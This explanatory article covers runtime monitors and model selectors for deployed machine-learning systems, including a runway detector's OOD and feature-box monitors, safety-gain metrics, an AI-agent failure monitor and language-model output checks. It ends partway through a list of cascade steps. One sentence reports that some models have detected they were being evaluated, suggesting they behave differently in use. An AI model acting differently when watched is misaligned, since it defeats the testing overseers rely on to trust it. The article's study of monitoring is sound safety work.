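# Runtime monitoring and model selection as safety controls for deployed AI systems

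## What runtime controls are and where they act

Runtime controls are safety measures that act on an AI system while people are using it. A runtime monitor examines each input, internal state or output of a running model and accepts or rejects the result. A selector chooses which of several models answers each input; language model researchers call it a router. Engineers add these components because models still make errors after testing, and in an aircraft or a hospital one error can injure someone.

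*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds the central part of a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land, and tests it on synthetic images. The full application calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so a model must first draw a box around the runway. The design assumes clear daylight. In fog, the model may still return a box and a confidence score, but neural networks are often very confident when they are wrong. Another component or a person then has little time to accept, reject or replace the box.

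A machine learning model is a mathematical function that has learned patterns from data and uses them to make predictions on new data. Here, each input is a single image. An error is an output that falls short of the standard of correctness chosen for the task. Dario and colleagues count the model as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway. A box matches only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes cover, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. By that standard, the unmonitored model was wrong on about a fifth of the ordinary test images. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is right. Nobody can list that set, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

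Fog is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. Fog changes how a scene looks but not its content. Other shifts change the content, such as when a kind of object appears that was not in the training images. An input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An OOD input does not necessarily cause an error, since the model may still box the runway correctly through thin fog. The model may also miss the runway on a clear day because an attacker has altered the image in a way a person would not notice.

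Engineers also specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The runway detector's ODD has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings; the aircraft is inside the normal approach path to exactly one runway; the whole runway is visible; and it is clear daylight, without fog or rain. Training data can fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 training images, but only 7,868 lay inside the approach path, and they discarded the rest.

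### From input to action

The experimental system runs three monitors in sequence. First, an ODD monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude, which sensors such as GPS would supply, are within the limits of the permitted approach. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. Next, an OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is at an extreme that the training images rarely or never reached. The last monitor runs after the model has processed the image. It compares the model's internal values with those from training images that the model got right, and rejects the model's box if they fall outside that range. The first two monitors can stop an image before the model runs.

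A written operating condition offers protection only if some component can measure it. In this row, the stated conditions exclude fog, but the ODD monitor cannot detect it because the dataset has no record of the weather. The monitor checks only position and attitude, so an aircraft perfectly lined up in thick fog passes. That leaves the OOD monitor, which will detect the fog if it has changed the brightness or the edges enough.

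What follows a check is a separate design decision. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, gives a monitor two jobs, to detect unsafe predictions and to carry out corrective actions (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) 

covers models that interpret images and other sensor data). The system can accept the answer. It can abstain, which for the runway detector would mean giving no position for this image and waiting for the next. It can call another model, perhaps one trained on foggy approaches, or hand the landing to the pilot, or enter a safe state, which near the ground would mean breaking off the approach and climbing away. Whatever takes over after a rejection is the fallback. Dario and colleagues tested acceptance and rejection only. Their experiment can therefore count the bad boxes that a monitor caught, but it cannot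 tell us whether the landings would have been safer.

A selector can act before or after a model runs. It can examine the input and choose which model to run. In a cascade, one model answers first and another runs only if that answer fails a check.

The right response to an alarm depends partly on how reliable the alarm is. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) evaluates a monitor for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. The monitor follows each agent through a simple map of states, learned from records of earlier runs, and raises an alarm when the agent keeps cycling through the same states or stays in one state for five steps or more. At a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict threshold for resetting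 an agent automatically, because a false alarm would destroy good work, and the looser one for alerting a person, who can check before acting. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, and no agent was actually reset, so it is unknown how many failing runs a reset would have rescued.

A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy, because an alarm that comes after the last moment for safe intervention is useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, asks designers to specify five things for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Monitors can also fail because of stale data, badly set thresholds, lost connections, or so many alerts that people stop paying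 attention to them. The framework therefore requires that protection on the machine keep working when a remote monitor fails.

### Three activities called monitoring

People use the word "monitoring" for much more than checks of this kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies it to any type of measurement of a system in operation. Its six categories range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, uses the word to mean continuously observing a system in production so that engineers learn of problems early. These definitions cover checking each input before anything uses the result, periodically measuring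 average performance, and reporting incidents after harm.

The runway monitors belong to the first activity. They check each image as it arrives and can keep a bad bounding box from reaching the aircraft's controls.

Periodic measurement covers many inputs at once. A team might check each week for data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, or for concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Correct answers are often unavailable during use, as Naveed and colleagues note, so teams watch the inputs and predictions for changes that suggest accuracy may have fallen. By the time an average drops, people have already acted on the wrong answers behind it. The team can then retrain or withdraw the model, which helps later users. Averages can also reveal a slow decline in which no single case looks alarming.

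Incident reporting starts later still, when someone has noticed a harm and written it down. Rao and colleagues treat it as a method that cuts across their six categories. A participant in one of their workshops remarked that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage, and Agarwal and Nene, whom they cite, point out that each incident database applies its own criteria. Incident records are useful for learning how systems fail but a poor basis for estimating how often, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many uses went well.

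Only a check on each input can stop an individual error. This distinction is easy to miss because a hospital can truthfully claim to monitor its model whether it measures the model's accuracy once a month or checks every scan before a doctor sees the result.

### Reasons for changing models

Designers have different reasons for replacing one model with another during use, and the word "fallback" tends to obscure which one applies.

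Sometimes another model is more likely to be right. Dario and colleagues point out that two models have different scopes, so one can succeed on an image where the other fails. The gain from switching depends on how much the scopes differ. For example, switching between two detectors doesn't help if both fail to detect the runway in the same fog. The gain also depends on whether a selector can tell which model to trust without knowing the right answer.

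A designer may instead switch to a simpler component because it has been verified. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes how mathematical proof can establish that a model has certain formal properties before it goes into a safety-critical system. This is not generally achievable for large models, according to NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on testing AI. This is a reason to keep a small, formally verified program ready to take over from a large model. The small program may well perform worse in ordinary use, and break off landings that the large model would have completed, but it will not violate the properties proved for it as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

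The remaining reason is to limit misuse. The operator of an AI assistant might send a suspicious request to a less capable model, expecting it to give a criminal less help. The weaker model doesn't have to be more accurate or to have been verified. If the request was innocent, the user will probably get a worse answer than the stronger model would have given.

Evidence for one of these reasons is not evidence for the others. A benchmark on which a selector raises accuracy does not show whether a backup controller respects its limits, and a proof that the controller respects its limits does not show that it is the better choice on a typical input. To find out whether switching an assistant to a weaker model reduces wrong answers or misuse, someone has to measure those outcomes as well as how often it switched. The term "model selection" can also cause confusion, because Ashmore and colleagues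 use it for an engineer's choice of a type of model before training, which has little to do with a selector at runtime.

### What testing leaves undone

The work done before release is called TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST uses evaluation as the broad term for determining, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure that measures particular characteristics, such as running the runway detector on a fixed set of images and counting its errors. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the requirements of its intended use, which requires knowing the user and the setting. A runway detector could pass verification against a specification that doesn't cover fog, but fail validation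 for an airline whose main airport is foggy all winter.

The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are not settled. NIST still asked readers how to define all four in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October 6, 2026. Ashmore and colleagues warn that machine-learning engineers also use "validation" in their own sense, to mean the repeated checks on a model during training that help developers adjust the training.

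Even thorough testing covers a finite number of inputs, while a deployed system will receive a practically unlimited number. If a model has a true error rate p, its chance of passing n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n. The runway test set has 2,212 images, so even a detector that made no error on any of them could still be wrong about once in 740 images. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 740 in a little over a minute. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test images are independent and resemble what the aircraft will encounter. In fact they show only 79 runways, and a test set of clear days contains no fog. NIST also calls test results time-bound, since a system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they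 were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, accordingly endorses an earlier call to make runtime monitoring part of TEVV.

### Two questions for the evidence

Rejecting a wrong output does not always prevent an error, because the fallback can also be wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 100 of those and 150 that the model got right. If the fallback is right on 80% of each group, it corrects 80 errors and introduces 30 new ones. The system then makes 50 fewer errors overall, even though the monitor caught 100.

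Runtime controls need to be judged against simpler alternatives. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports that its monitor reached an F1 score of 0.904 on recorded runs of SWE-agent, an AI agent for software tasks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and its maximum is 1. The paper also reports a lift of 1.02. Lift ordinarily means the ratio between a detector's success and what one would get without it, and on that reading the monitor added about 2%. This can happen when most runs fail, because even an alarm that always sounds will be right most of the time. Similarly, a selector that beats the average of its models has achieved little if using one of those models for every input would have done better.

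## How a monitor recognises a likely error

A monitor accepts or rejects an answer before anyone knows whether the answer is right, so it measures something that tends to accompany errors, such as unusual darkness in an image or low model confidence. It reduces the measurement to a single score and compares that score with a threshold. The monitor works only as well as its score tracks the model's actual errors, and researchers designed many popular scores to track something else.

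### Three boundaries that do not coincide

An input can lie outside the ODD, outside the training distribution or outside the model scope. Engineers draw the boundary of the ODD when they write down the operating conditions. The training data determine which inputs are out-of-distribution. The scope depends on the model itself, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it formally. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the right answer, the scope is

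D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor would accept every input in D_f and reject all others. Retraining the model changes f and therefore D_f, so a monitor that suits the old model may not suit the new one. The training distribution, however, does not depend on which model engineers train on it.

Guérin and colleagues show how far the training distribution and the scope can differ. They brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and tested a classifier on them. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. If a monitor that recognised factor-2 images perfectly received 1,000 of them and 1,000 originals, it would reject all the brightened images, including about 804 that the classifier got right, and accept all the originals, including about 63 that the classifier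 got wrong. It is also unclear whether factor-2 images should count as out-of-distribution, because the images themselves provide no cutoff. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

Entirely new classes are the easiest case for OOD detection. A classifier of cats and dogs cannot be right about a frog, so rejecting the frog never discards a correct prediction. But the classifier also makes mistakes on cats and dogs, which a detector of unfamiliar images can miss. In at least half of 18 experiments with new classes, a simulated detector that recognised every unfamiliar image would have missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors.

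The ODD does not match the training data either. A clear-day approach to a desert airport can meet every written condition for the runway detector and still look unlike anything in a training set without deserts. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD because engineers are supposed to collect data that represent the ODD. They acknowledge that this is a choice and that, in theory, neither set has to contain the other.

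Papers use these terms differently. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the signal they use, so they count any check on a model's internal values or output as a model-scope monitor, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector. They do this because an odd internal value can come from an odd image or from a fault in how the model processed an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) bases its definition of scope on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal description of the scene. The paper defines an input as in scope if that description contains the features that the last part of the model relies on, though the model could still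 give a wrong answer for such an input.

For safety, a monitor should be judged by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses this definition too. Many methods built for out-of-distribution detection can still be used, but engineers have to test them against the model's errors.

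### Checks on the conditions and the input

The simplest monitor is a list of limits. The runway system's ODD monitor checks six quantities and accepts only when all six are within their limits. In addition to meeting the limits on distance and roll, the aircraft must be on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies no more than 4 degrees to either side of the approach line. Its nose must be between level and 8 degrees down, and turned no more than 10 degrees left or right. An aircraft with its nose one degree up fails, even if the other five values are within their limits.

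This monitor needs position and attitude sensors but not the image. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that rules work well for catching hardware faults and software crashes but don't extend to a model's predictions, because a learned model has no full written specification from which to derive a rule for a correct answer. The position limits also have little to do with the model's accuracy, which does not drop sharply at 4.1 degrees off the line. The monitor will therefore reject some images the model gets right and accept every error inside the limits.

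Such a rule raises the alarm only after the aircraft has crossed a limit. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a learned alternative that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. This could leave more time to respond, though the prediction can be wrong.

Dario and colleagues compare images with the training data using a method adapted from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), a paper motivated by future air taxis. They calculate the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of every training image. Entropy is ordinarily H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of pixels with value k. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one in which 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8.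 For each property, they fit a curve to the training values and use its quantiles as cut-offs to exclude the extremes, for example the most extreme 1%. The monitor accepts a new image only if all four properties fall between their cut-offs.

If an engineer sets cut-offs that exclude the highest and lowest 1% of values for each of the four properties, up to 8% of ordinary images could fail at least one test. The monitor can also miss anything that barely changes these properties, such as a truck parked on the runway. And because it checks each property separately, it will accept an image whose brightness and entropy are each normal but never occurred together in training.

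A more elaborate input check uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on the same images as the main model, and the monitor rejects any image that differs too much from its reconstruction. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, this check is more likely than simple image statistics to catch a change in content. But two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well may still cause the main model to make an error.

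### Checks on the model's output and internal values

A classifier first calculates a raw number for each class, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The most common output monitor takes the highest class probability, s(x) = max p_c, and accepts the answer if s(x) is at least some threshold τ. With logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, the highest probability is 0.94, so the answer passes a threshold of 0.9. The monitor needs only the model's output, and the calculation takes almost no time.

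The weakness of using the highest probability is that the probabilities only compare the known classes with each other. Subtracting 10 from every logit above gives −6, −9 and −10, but the highest probability is still 0.94. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell trucks from cars, which may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars. An alternative, the energy score, uses log Σ exp(z_k), which reflects the overall level of the logits. It is about 4.1 for the original logits and −5.9 for the lowered ones. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce low logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

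Li and colleagues also object that low confidence often indicates an ambiguous input rather than an unfamiliar one. This is a serious problem for an OOD detector, but it matters much less for a monitor meant to catch errors, because a model is more likely to be wrong when two classes fit an image about equally well. Confident errors are the main problem for both, which is why Mohseni and colleagues warn that a monitor using a neural network's probabilities is not guaranteed to predict the network's failures.

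Other monitors use the model's features, the internal values from which it calculates its answer. One common method measures the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies. Engineers run the training images through the model and record the features e(x), usually from the layer just before the logits. They then calculate the average μ_c for each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new input, the monitor finds the squared distance to the nearest class average:

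d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

and rejects the input if d(x) exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 unit within a class, another varies by 5, and the two are unrelated. A departure of 5 units adds 25 to d(x) if it occurs in the steady feature, but only 1 in the variable feature.

A distance-based monitor fails when the model has never learned the features that distinguish the new input from its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance could identify dogs as new. Learning these classes did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, and the two overlapped heavily in its features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen dog a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen image from the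 trained classes.

The distance also includes many features that are irrelevant to what makes an input unfamiliar. With larger models, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a known set of unfamiliar images, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who does not know what the system will encounter cannot choose them in advance.

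Box abstraction replaces the distance with a simple range for each feature. The runway system's version works in these steps:

1. Run the training images through the detector and record a vector of values for each runway box that it predicts.
2. Keep only the vectors from correct predictions.
3. Divide the vectors into clusters of similar ones.
4. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value in every dimension. These limits form a box in feature space.
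5. In use, accept a prediction if its vector falls inside at least one of these boxes, and reject it otherwise.

The clusters matter because a box can include regions with no training data. If the correct vectors run diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a single box around them also contains (0, 1), which may be far from every correct example. Several small boxes along the diagonal leave out most of that corner. A single stray point can also stretch a box, which is why step 2 discards the errors. Guérin and colleagues' classifier got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but many of these were outliers. With misclassified training images dropped, a simple box monitor caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed. If the detector misses the runway completely, it predicts no bounding box and produces no vector for the monitor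 to check, so the designer needs a separate rule for that case.

### Comparing several answers

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. If M models classify an image and the most popular class receives v votes, a simple disagreement score is 1 − v/M, and the monitor rejects the answer if the score is too high. If five models vote 4–1, the score is 0.2. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that uses fewer resources, runs one model several times while randomly switching off some of its internal units, and measures how much the answers vary.

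Agreement is informative only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If five models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, independently, all five will be wrong together on one input in 100,000. If they all fail on the same foggy images, they can be wrong together on 10% of inputs, and they may give the same wrong answer every time. This is more likely if they were all trained on the same clear-day images. Both methods also multiply the computing time, which may make them too slow for an aircraft or a car that has to respond at once.

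A monitor can also compare successive video frames, because objects do not usually jump about or vanish from one frame to the next. For the runway detector, a monitor could calculate the overlap between the current box and the previous one, as a share of the total area they cover, and reject the current box if that share is below 0.5. Other monitors look for flicker, meaning an object that disappears and comes back, or learn what size of box is normal in each part of the picture. These monitors need a sequence of outputs and some knowledge of how fast things move in it. They miss mistakes that the detector repeats in every frame, and they can flag a correct output when a sudden change is real. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving simulation built by the same four researchers who ran the brightness experiment.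 Its monitor treats a box that appears suddenly in front of the car as a possible false detection, yet the hazard in the simulation is a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor responded by braking, so mistaking the pedestrian for a false detection did no harm, but it would have been dangerous to discard the box and drive on.

Other sensors can provide a more independent comparison. A laser scanner can check whether the shapes a camera model has outlined match the distances to real surfaces, and a second camera can reveal an object that the first missed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* notes that this works mainly for tasks that involve geometry. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that there is an object by the road, but not that the object is a sign showing a speed limit of 30.

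In another approach the survey covers, engineers train the model itself to reject inputs as well as answer them. Training the two abilities together can improve performance on a particular task, but any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model, and a separate safety team cannot build the monitor independently. The survey does not name a best method. Different methods and layers do well on different datasets, and when some of its authors tested several monitors, the results fell short of those in the original papers.

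### Detecting drift over a window of inputs

A gradual change may never produce an input strange enough to reject, but engineers can detect it by tracking a window of recent inputs. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of inputs out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level, and note that tracking this over consecutive data could reveal a decline. Measuring accuracy requires right answers, which are often missing during use, so engineers can use the share of inputs that a monitor rejects as a substitute.

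Suppose an OOD monitor normally rejects 5% of inputs. In a window of 400 independent inputs, it should reject about 20, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. An engineer might set the drift alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which means 34 or more rejections. A longer window can detect a smaller change but takes longer to fill. Successive camera images, however, are not independent. At ten images a second, 400 images cover only 40 seconds of one flight, and a single patch of haze could cause dozens of rejections in a row. The test can also miss concept drift, because the right answers can change while the inputs look the same.

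### Monitoring a language model's answers

Two answers from a language model can be worded differently and both be right. This changes how a monitor compares answers, but the monitor still calculates a score and applies a threshold.

An output classifier is a separate model that examines the finished answer, often together with the question. Developers train it on examples labelled by people, and it returns an estimated probability that the answer belongs to a certain category. The operator blocks answers above a threshold. The labels determine what the classifier can detect. If they mark instructions for making weapons, the classifier is not trained to detect a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. To catch wrong doses, developers need examples of right and wrong ones, and the classifier may still fail on drugs missing from those examples.

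Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words. The monitor groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the share in the largest group. If eight of ten solutions to an arithmetic problem end in the same number, the score is 0.8. Grouping is easy for numbers and harder for paragraphs, where another model may have to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The score measures how stable the answer is. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it ten times out of ten, and a model asked to suggest a name for a café may give ten different answers that are all acceptable.

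A second model can also check an answer. It receives the question and the proposed answer, perhaps with a reference document, and returns a verdict or a probability that the answer is right. This is most promising when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a checker can substitute a proposed solution into an equation it could not solve. When the checker has to rely on what it learned in training, it may share the first model's mistakes, especially if both learned from similar text. It can also reject a correct but unusual answer.

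Testing whether any of these scores tracks correctness requires questions with known answers, and the result may not hold for other kinds of question. A high test result can also mean little when most of the answers are wrong, as with the agent monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces*.

### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Three figures describe the result of running a monitor on n test inputs with known answers. Write m(x) = 1 when the monitor rejects the answer to x, and m(x) = 0 when it accepts. Then:

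- Safety gain (SG) = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 1) / n
- Residual hazard (RH) = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 0) / n
- Availability cost (AC) = (number of inputs with f(x) = Ω(x) and m(x) = 1) / n

Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the monitor caught an error, residual hazard is the share on which it missed one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejected a right answer. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's original error rate. Dividing the safety gain by that error rate gives the monitor's recall, the fraction of errors it caught.

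Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a monitor rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09. The monitor accepts the other 850 answers, a coverage of 85%. Of these, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%. A monitor that rejected 150 answers at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the error rate at about 10%.

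Moving the threshold changes all three figures. The middle row below shows the monitor just described, and the other two show hypothetical results for the same score with a looser and a stricter threshold.

| Threshold | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 18 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.018 | 7.4% |
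| Middle | 60 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 4.7% |
| Strict | 80 | 270 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 3.1% |

Moving the threshold from loose to middle catches 30 more errors and rejects 72 more correct answers, or 2.4 for each extra error caught. Moving it from middle to strict catches only 20 more errors and rejects another 180 correct answers, or 9 for each. Rejecting everything would bring the residual hazard to zero, but the system would never use the model. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how good the fallback is. Some methods for setting the threshold come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the system meets their assumptions.

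These formulas treat every error as equally harmful and every input as separate. Guerin and colleagues, who introduced the three metrics, defined them more generally. Safety gain is how much the monitor changes a measure of the system's future safety, residual hazard is how far the system still falls short of the safety it would have with a perfect model, and availability cost is how much progress the system loses on its task. Anyone using the general version has to state what counts as harm and what happens after an alarm.

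The counting method made a large difference in the driving simulation. Across 53 runs of 220 frames each, with various image faults, counting frame by frame gave a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. When the researchers counted accidents and the frames in which the car was still moving, the availability cost was 0.800. Without the monitor, accidents would have occurred in 15% of the runs, and the monitor prevented half of them. A small rate of false alarms per frame is enough to make the availability cost this high. If 6.5% of frames independently caused a false alarm, the car would stop within 20 frames about three times in four.

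Under the general definition, safety gain can be negative. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone that must find an emergency landing site. When the monitor rejects every candidate site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a safe site can therefore bring the drone down on a road.

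## How a system chooses which model answers

A selector has to choose a model before anyone knows which answer is right. It therefore estimates each model's chance of error on the input and uses the model with the lowest estimate. If ê(x, a) is the estimated probability that model a is wrong on input x, the selector's rule is

s(x) = argmin_a ê(x, a),

where argmin_a means "the model a that gives the lowest value". Suppose an aircraft carries two runway detectors, one trained on clear approaches and the other on foggy ones. For a hazy image, the selector estimates a 30% chance of error for the clear-weather detector and 12% for the fog detector, so it uses the fog detector. Estimates of 60% and 24% would have led to the same choice. To pick the better model, a selector only has to rank the models correctly. If it must also decide whether either of them is good enough to use, the estimates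 themselves have to be accurate.

### From algorithm selection to language-model routers

The idea goes back to Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a Purdue University technical report that appeared as a paper in 1976. Given a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms that can solve them, and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each instance, the task is to find a rule that matches every instance with the best algorithm for it. Running all the algorithms to find the best one would defeat the purpose, so practical selectors replace the true performance with an estimate that is quick to compute, as *Run2Survive* (2020) explains. The estimate depends on features of the instance. For a delivery route, these might include the number of stops and how tightly they cluster.

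Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) report in *Automated Algorithm Selection* that practical methods for selecting algorithms took several decades to arrive. Much of this research is about running time, which is easy to measure after a run. Checking whether a model's answer was right is often harder, so a system that chooses between models usually has poorer data to learn from.

Dynamic classifier selection applies the idea to models that sort inputs into classes. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, judged each classifier by its accuracy on examples close to the new input, and tested the method on five real datasets. The usual procedure has four steps:

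1. Run every classifier on a set of labelled examples and record which ones it gets right.
2. When a new input arrives, find the K examples most similar to it. Researchers call this group the region of competence.
3. Calculate each classifier's accuracy on those K examples.
4. Use the classifier with the highest accuracy there.

With K = 10, the system prefers a classifier that was right on nine of the neighbours to one that was right on six, even if the second is better overall. Ten examples give only a rough estimate, so a difference between nine and eight means very little. A larger K gives a steadier estimate but includes examples that are less like the input. *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018) notes that the method can be only as good as the way it defines the region. A few wrong labels among the neighbours can make the best classifier look like the worst, and *A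 Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter* (2018) notes that selection tends to fail when the region contains many noisy examples.

Selection can work even when the neighbours belong to a different class from the new input, as long as the same classifiers tend to succeed on both. It therefore requires less of the neighbours than the simpler alternative raised in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018), which is to skip the classifiers and copy the most common label among the neighbours.

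Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Saadallah and Jakobs, in *Online Explainable Forecasting using Regions of Competence*, describe systems that forecast a series of measurements, such as heartbeats, and pair each forecasting model with a second model that learns to predict the size of its error. Other systems they review store stretches of past data on which each model did best, then choose the model whose stored stretch is closest to the latest data. An engineer can look at the matching stretch to see why the system chose that model. Both approaches have little basis for choosing a model when the new data resemble nothing in the record.

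A language-model router turns a request into features and predicts which model should answer. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deciding how much computing and checking each request should get, cites one such router, RouteLLM. It learns from preference data to choose between a stronger and a weaker model. Preferences are easier to collect than verified answers, but people can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A router trained on preferences therefore predicts which answer people will like, which may not be the correct one.

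### How much selection can gain

Selection can reduce errors only where the models fail on different inputs. To measure the most that selection could achieve, researchers imagine a perfect selector, which makes an error only when every model is wrong. *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection* (2018) calls this selector the Oracle.

Suppose model A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs and model B on 150. If B fails wherever A does, even the perfect selector makes 100 errors, which is no better than always using A. If they share only 20 errors, the perfect selector makes 20, so selection could remove up to 80 of A's errors.

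A real selector will not remove all 80 avoidable errors. Its choice matters only on the 210 inputs that exactly one model gets right (130 for A and 80 for B). Always using A is correct on 62% of these, so the selector has to choose correctly on more than 62% of them to do better. At 70%, it makes 63 wrong choices. Adding the 20 errors that both models share gives 83 errors in total, so the selector closes 21% of the gap between always using A and a perfect selector.

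Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors for combinatorial problems, such as planning routes, closed between 25% and 96% of the performance gap between the best single algorithm and a perfect selector. They expect large gains when the algorithms have complementary strengths and features that are quick to compute indicate which one to use. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that a perfect selector would have been 31.8 times as fast on average as the best single solver on the 2017 running-time problems, although the actual entries fell short of that.

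When models can be right by luck, the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, overstates what a real selector can achieve. If ten models guess independently at random on a yes-or-no question, at least one is right 1,023 times in 1,024, so the perfect selector would be right that often. No real selector could do better than chance, because nothing about the question indicates which guess is correct.

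### Choosing before any model runs

The simplest design uses only the input:

1. The selector calculates features of the input.
2. It estimates each model's chance of error.
3. It runs the model with the lowest estimate and returns the answer.

A written rule is sometimes enough to choose the model. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, gives the example of deploying different models in different geographic regions. Such a rule takes almost no time to apply and is easy to check, but it works only if the models' strengths differ by location.

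Only one model runs, so the added delay is small. But the selector has no access to that model's answer. If the fog detector wrongly draws a box across a motorway, the system will return that box unless a separate monitor rejects it.

### Cascades

A cascade uses an answer as further evidence:

1. A cheap model answers the input.
2. A monitor gives the answer a score, such as the share of repeated attempts that agree.
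3. If the score passes the threshold, the system returns the answer.
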